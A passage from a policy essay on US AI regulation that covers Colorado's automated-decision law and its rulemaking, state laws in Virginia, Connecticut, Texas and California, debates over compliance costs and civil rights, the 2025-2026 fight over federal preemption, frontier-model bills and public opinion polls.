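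But she cannot sue over a missing notice. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the law in the first year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law also exempts insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms, and most health-care providers except in employment matters.

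### The unfinished rules

Weiser must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. He proposed a draft on 11 August, issued a revised version on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The rules were apparently still not final in early December.

Much of the dispute is over which tools the law covers. A tool counts only if it "materially influences" a decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) noted that the August draft contained two competing tests, and that the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. The October draft adopted one test and kept the August draft's presumption that an applicant's score influenced the outcome if a recruiter looked at the score and the outcome matched it. The employer can rebut this, for example with evidence that the recruiter independently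 reviewed substantial other information.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, wants that presumption removed. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a good recruiter and a good tool will often agree. That is true, but somebody has to carry the burden of proof, and only the employer can record how its recruiter reached a decision. The Chamber also opposes a rule that would let applicants obtain their scores, arguing that people could use them to work out how a model operates. But an applicant who doesn't know her score would struggle to tell a reviewer what went wrong.

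The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, made the opposite complaint at the October hearing. According to EPIC, its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

The court's order may at first matter more than either complaint. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, so if Weiser adopts them on 1 January, the deadline is 29 January. He cannot pursue violations that occur before the judge rules on that request or in the two weeks after. The law will take effect on schedule, but companies could break it for weeks or months without penalty. xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint, because the new law dropped most of what the company had challenged. As of mid-November, the docket had no substantive entries since April.

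### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

Virginia's legislature passed its version, HB 2094, in February 2025. The bill required reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, but it covered fewer tools than Colorado's law because it applied only when the AI's output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. He said it would discourage investment and new jobs, that existing laws protected consumers, and that small firms without legal departments would suffer most.

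In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney's SB 2 passed the state Senate in 2024, but the House never voted on it after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. Lamont did not want Connecticut to regulate AI alone. Maroney narrowed the bill in 2025 and the Senate passed it again, but the House again did not vote.

Connecticut took a different approach with a law, signed by Lamont on 2 June 2026, that regulates several separate subjects, including hiring tools, companion chatbots and synthetic content. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes the employment part as mainly requiring disclosure. Since October 2026 employers have had to state in their official layoff notices whether AI contributed to the layoffs, and from October 2027 they must disclose more about their automated hiring tools. The law also clarifies that using an automated system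 is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed a bill in December 2024 that would have required a duty of care and impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. In March 2025, before the legislature voted on it, he replaced it with HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. HB 149 forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it specifies that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot fix.

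The Texas law adds almost nothing in the case of the résumé screener. The gap between 50 and 30 would not violate it unless someone meant to exclude women, and intentional discrimination in hiring was already illegal. Supporters can answer that the law is meant to punish bad conduct and spare honest companies the paperwork. But it leaves a developer that never checks for bias at less legal risk than one that checks, finds a problem and sells the product anyway.

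Both chambers passed an EU-style bill in Colorado and Virginia, and Connecticut's Senate passed one twice. Governors of both parties then resisted, mostly because they feared that employers and investors would go elsewhere. That fear may apply less to a federal law, because a company can leave Colorado for Texas much more easily than it can leave the American market. Polis and Lamont also objected partly to a state acting alone. But S. 3312, which would have applied nationwide, failed too.

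Not every state gave up on advance review. California's privacy regulator used an existing privacy law, rather than a general AI act, to adopt rules in 2025 that require larger businesses to assess the risks before they use automated tools for significant decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the state's separate rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027, cover only tools that replace human judgement. Those rules would not cover the screener if a recruiter properly weighed its score and other information.

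### What would the duties cost?

Free-market think tanks mainly complained that Colorado's 2024 law would cost too much, that it was unclear what it covered and that small firms would suffer most. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* (2024) warned of "costly new compliance mechanisms" and of conflicting state laws. No company ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so nobody has measured its cost. The Chamber complains that Colorado's Department of Law has published no cost estimate even for the lighter 2026 law.

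In the best-known estimate, from 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, put the cost of the EU's draft AI Act to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. He also calculated that a small business with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Most of that would go toward setting up a quality-management system, meaning company-wide procedures for controlling how the business designs and tests its products.

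Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of the Centre for European Policy Studies rejected the €31 billion total. They had worked on the study for the European Commission that supplied Mueller's figures. They objected that the total came from applying a compliance cost of about 17% to all spending on AI, although only around a tenth of systems would be high-risk. The 17% was also a maximum, for companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. Applying the 17% only to spending on high-risk systems brings the total down to roughly €3 billion.

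The rebuttal refutes the headline number, but the concern about small firms remains. A €400,000 cost would be 2% of annual revenue for the Ohio company but 20% for a competitor with €2 million in revenue. Complying with Colorado's 2024 law would probably have cost less because the law did not require a quality-management system. But its small-firm exemption covered only deployers, so a ten-person developer would have had to meet all the developer duties.

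Legislators cut most of the duties in the replacement law, but companies still cannot be sure which tools it covers. Legislators changed "substantial factor" to "materially influence", and the state needed a presumption and a set of examples to explain the new term. Any law that applies only to important uses of AI has to define which uses count. Vagueness is therefore a better argument for clear definitions than for dropping impact assessments.

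### The civil-rights case

Civil-rights groups argue that applicants cannot contest a decision if they don't know software made it, and that since 2025 they can expect little help from federal investigators in finding a pattern of bias. EPIC therefore criticised the new Colorado law in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) for removing the "safety and testing requirements" and leaving individuals unable to enforce their rights in court.

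Two federal bills would fill the gap in different ways. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and have revised it several times. It would have the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess how their automated systems affect people in decisions on jobs, credit, housing and similar matters, and to send the agency summaries. The current version covers companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue or data on more than a million people. It also covers developers with over $5 million in revenue that supply those companies, so the Ohio company would have duties when it sold to a large employer. Applicants could not sue under the bill.

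Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, goes further by prohibiting algorithms that cause an unjustified disparate impact in such decisions, whoever built them. If a developer's first check showed that harm was plausible, an independent auditor would have to evaluate the system before release. People harmed by a violation could sue, and completing the required paperwork would not be a defense for a biased product. The bill would also expose developers to much more litigation than the EU Act does, and a cautious vendor might stop selling to employers it could not supervise. Neither bill has become law.

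New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An independent auditor must compare how the tool treats applicants by sex and by race, and the employer must publish the results. But when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An audit duty seems to achieve little if companies can so easily decide that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks.

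### Assessments or rights?

Some legal scholars who want stronger regulation of AI doubt that risk is the right basis for it. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation tends to start from the assumption that society will adopt a technology, and then tries to reduce the damage. It works best on harms that can be quantified and poorly on others, such as the indignity of losing a job because of a score that nobody will explain. She adds that it does little for people who have already been harmed, offering them neither a hearing nor compensation. She notes that lawmakers have mostly chosen a mild form of risk regulation, in which companies assess and manage their own risks.

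Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that companies under commercial and legal pressure tend to turn impact assessments into a formality. The assessments depend on companies asking themselves awkward questions in good faith. He still supports them, partly because they make companies document choices that outsiders could not otherwise study.

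Kaminski wants legislators to combine stricter kinds of risk regulation, such as licensing and monitoring after release, with liability and individual rights. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), she and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge significant automated decisions and should get enough notice and explanation to do so properly.

Colorado has now tried roughly the reverse of the approach she criticises. It dropped the company assessments and kept the individual rights, though these are limited and only the attorney general can enforce them. For an applicant whose résumé the software misread, the rights may well be more useful than the assessments. But bias against women as a group shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and an applicant's right to contest her own rejection gives her no way to do that.

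## The fight over federal preemption, 2025 and 2026

In 2023, senators debated what a federal AI law should require. By spring 2025, partly because of Colorado's 2024 law, Republican leaders in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and at first they offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

### Why the Trump administration rejected European rules

The administration's main reason for seeking preemption was competition, above all with China. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and complained that European digital laws burdened American companies. The AI Action Plan that July extended the argument to the states. Officials also objected to rules against algorithmic bias, which they saw as pressure to make AI politically slanted.

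The competition argument is strongest for the few companies racing Chinese laboratories to build the best models. A bias test on résumé software does not slow those companies. The administration could answer that the race also depends on how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI, and that paperwork discourages them from adopting it. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

### The ten-year moratorium

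In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the ban covered laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that made AI easier to use.

Republicans put the ban on state AI laws in a budget bill because it could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. But Senate rules bar such bills from including provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that a state would have to suspend its AI laws to receive certain federal broadband funds. After a dispute over whether this endangered the states' shares of an existing $42 billion programme, Cruz tied the condition to $500 million in new funds. A state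 could in theory have kept its laws by turning down the money.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws that protect children and musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with exemptions, but she then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

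The Senate clearly rejected preemption without federal rules to replace state ones, but the vote is weaker evidence against preemption in general than it looks. Cruz himself voted to remove the preemption provision once the deal had collapsed. Sen. Marsha Blackburn later proposed a bill that, according to her summary, would displace state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models but also impose federal duties on their developers.

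### What an executive order can do to state law

The White House tried again that autumn, asking Congress to put preemption in the annual defence bill, but Republicans left it out. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead.

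An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot repeal or suspend a state law. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but that takes an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency issues with powers Congress gave it. Trump's order therefore put pressure on the states indirectly:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list burdensome state laws and make some broadband money unavailable to states that had them.
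- The federal communications and trade commissions had to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The order singled out Colorado, and four months later the Justice Department joined xAI's suit there. A state can resist this kind of pressure, but it has to pay for lawyers and may lose grants while it waits for a ruling.

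In March 2026 the White House released its draft for Congress, a legislative framework, and asked Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and could decide how their own agencies used AI. They could not regulate AI development, because the White House considered it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

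That reasoning fits frontier models, which a laboratory trains once and offers everywhere, better than it fits hiring. When a Denver employer rejects a Denver applicant, the decision is as local as any other that state employment law covers.

### Washington starts to check models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at cyberattack and defence than any before it. The White House had dismissed such risks for months, but it then issued an order for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the cyber abilities of frontier models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a related model. In practice, this meant Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

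In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime. Altman had asked senators for licences in 2023, but with an agency, published tests and outside audits. Anthropic instead got an abrupt order, without due process, under a law not written for AI. Bullock argues that even if the decision was right, the government should not have to improvise the next one.

The administration has since expanded its checks. By early December, the White House's task force on superintelligence had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration can no longer easily argue that checks before release are incompatible with American leadership. But its checks apply only to a handful of models that might cause a disaster, and they don't support the case for impact assessments in hiring or lending.

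### Three state laws on frontier models

States regulated frontier models first. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. All three address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California requires them to update the plan every year and requires developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model. California gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. New York and Illinois normally allow 72 hours. Illinois also requires independent audits.

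These laws require disclosure more than safety. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make the company give more detail.

### The federal bills of 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned much of the three state laws into federal law and, for three years, blocked state laws on developing AI models. States could still have regulated how people and companies used AI.

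The table compares it with the main proposals that followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the main source for the two newest House bills and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) is the main source for the Senate draft.

| Proposal | Covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
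| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations | Publish model reports and report incidents; large developers also publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors | Commerce Department, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Blocks laws on developing models for three years; leaves laws on use |
| Senate duty-of-care draft (September, no text published) | The most capable models | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, which could block a release; companies could appeal to a court | Overrides state AI laws |
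| FRONTIER Act (revised, 19 November) | Frontier developers | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department; government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act (outline 19 November, draft in December) | Frontier developers | Meet government safety standards, admit government evaluators and accept liability for some harms | Commerce Department, which can block a release | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
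| MONITOR Act (December) | Advanced models | Obtain approval before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

None of these proposals puts hiring or credit software in a risk tier. The Ohio company would have no duties under any of the House bills, and probably none under the Senate ones. Colorado could still require notices and human review.

Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz are negotiating the duty-of-care draft. Thune and Klobuchar's 2023 bill covered housing, jobs and credit, but Cruz described the new talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. The shift in focus seems to have followed events. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and its allies cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts as the reasons to act. No comparable event has put biased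 hiring software on the agenda.

Some proposals do have tiers of another kind. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, sorted developers by size. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds were $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers needed continuous outside assessment of their precautions.

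*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to the European principle. It proposes that federal agencies assign each model a hazard level, with required safeguards for each level, much as the government does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Both schemes regulate in proportion to danger, but they base their tiers on who built the model or what it can do, rather than how people use it.

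Other members of Congress wanted to go further. In July, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous model, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

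### How far should preemption reach?

The House sponsors retreated on preemption with each version. The June draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, including laws that were not about safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would override California's requirement to publish summaries of training data.

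Development is also hard to separate from use. Colorado requires the Ohio company to give employers documents about its software's data and limits. A court might treat that as a rule about selling the software, which the draft would have allowed, or as a rule about how the company builds it. The Future of Privacy Forum warned of this uncertainty for employment laws that put duties on developers before deployment.

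The July bill narrowed the ban to state rules on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and expressly preserved state rules on the use of AI. Trahan's revised bill in November dropped the override of stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December, so the bill may have lost its leading Republican over the change.

The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its sponsors describe it as a federal floor, not a ceiling, meaning that states could set stricter rules. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to adopt their own safeguards. Most of the bill's duties would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

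### The best case for one national rule, and the states' reply

Bullock argues that the federal government could regulate AI more competently than the states, which is a better argument for federal rules than the familiar one that 50 sets of rules cost companies more than one. Illinois lets AI companies pay their own auditors and requires only that audits follow "generally accepted" standards, which hardly exist yet. Auditors may then compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, forbid conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements. The federal government also has far more expertise and money than any state, and it is responsible for national security. Bullock wants it to start building its expertise now, because it could not do so in a few months after a crisis.

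This is a strong argument for a federal law, but a weaker one for a ceiling on state rules. A good federal audit system could operate while California kept its own disclosure rules. Conflicting state requirements are a harder problem, because a developer could not satisfy two states that demanded incompatible changes to the same model. In that case, Congress would have good reason to choose one requirement. Bullock would accept federal safety rules that displaced only state rules on the same subjects. He opposed the June draft because a court would probably read its preemption more broadly.

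Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass an AI law, while states have passed several. The June draft copied parts of California's law almost word for word. A federal law's effect also depends on the administration that enforces it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the new system, had generally been sceptical about AI safety. If federal law bars states from setting stricter rules and the department does little, states can't step in. In its September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

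Ordinary employers and software vendors might gain little from any of the House bills. The patchwork that troubles the Ohio company (Colorado's notices, New York City's audits and California's privacy rules) mainly concerns how AI is used. A business lobby that wants to end that patchwork needs a much broader law, closer to the moratorium the Senate rejected or to an economy-wide law with real duties and preemption.

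### Where companies and investors stand

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It asked for licensing in 2023, but in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By June 2026 it was hosting a federal blueprint that called for mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that CAISI could not block a model under the plan, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline, which means that understaffing at CAISI would not delay releases.

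Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the 2025 moratorium as too blunt, and the company supported SB 53. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would displace some state laws. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

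Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. That is a fair reading, since the Commerce Department had met no such test in June. But the lack of any test made the June order, which targeted Anthropic, so open to abuse.

In December, Amodei went further and proposed mandatory risk assessments, audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises these statements and the reply from White House adviser David Sacks, who called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

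Google told the White House in 2025 that it wanted federal law to displace state rules on frontier models and existing regulators to handle particular uses. That June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Meta also set up political groups to support state candidates who favour light regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that government should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone, because start-ups cannot afford the compliance staff that large companies have. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised over $100 million. In December 2026 Brockman and Altman called for standards to keep people in control of advanced AI.

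In 2023, IBM supported combining duties for high-risk uses with federal preemption. The main remaining supporter of that combination is BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include IBM and Microsoft. BSA accepts mandatory impact assessments for high-risk uses and wants a single national standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium and opposes much of what remains of Colorado's law. The two groups differ partly because large software companies already document their products for corporate customers, while many of the Chamber's members would have new paperwork as deployers.

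### What the polls measure

Americans consistently say they want more regulation of AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. Not going far enough worried 58% of them more, while 21% worried more about going too far.

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention costs to small firms or competition from China, which opponents of the rules would consider the main reasons to choose speed.

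A YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies in late 2025 found that 57% of respondents opposed blocking state AI laws and 19% supported it. The institute campaigns against preemption, so the result deserves some caution, though the margin is wide.

The Pew and Gallup questions measure support for regulation in general, and the YouGov question measures opposition to preemption. None of them covers risk tiers. Someone who wants "more regulation" might mean a European-style law, a ban on superintelligence or better enforcement of existing laws.

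### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. Bills from the current Congress expire then and will have to be reintroduced. They include the July FRONTIER Act, for which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after its referral to two committees.

Most directly, Republicans can no longer pass a moratorium through a budget bill with only their own votes. Democrats will also decide which AI bills reach committee and the floor. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair. Her October framework addresses both catastrophic risks and "other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). That leaves room for rules on hiring and credit, although the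 framework's title emphasizes frontier AI.

President Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He might sign a frontier-model law, because his administration already tests models and wants outside audits. He is much less likely to sign an EU-style law, because it would revive the bias duties that his Justice Department went to court to stop. He might accept some of those duties in return for preemption, but Democrats have less reason to offer preemption than they did in June.

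Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. California is already adding to that patchwork. Its legislators introduced bills on 7 December that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).
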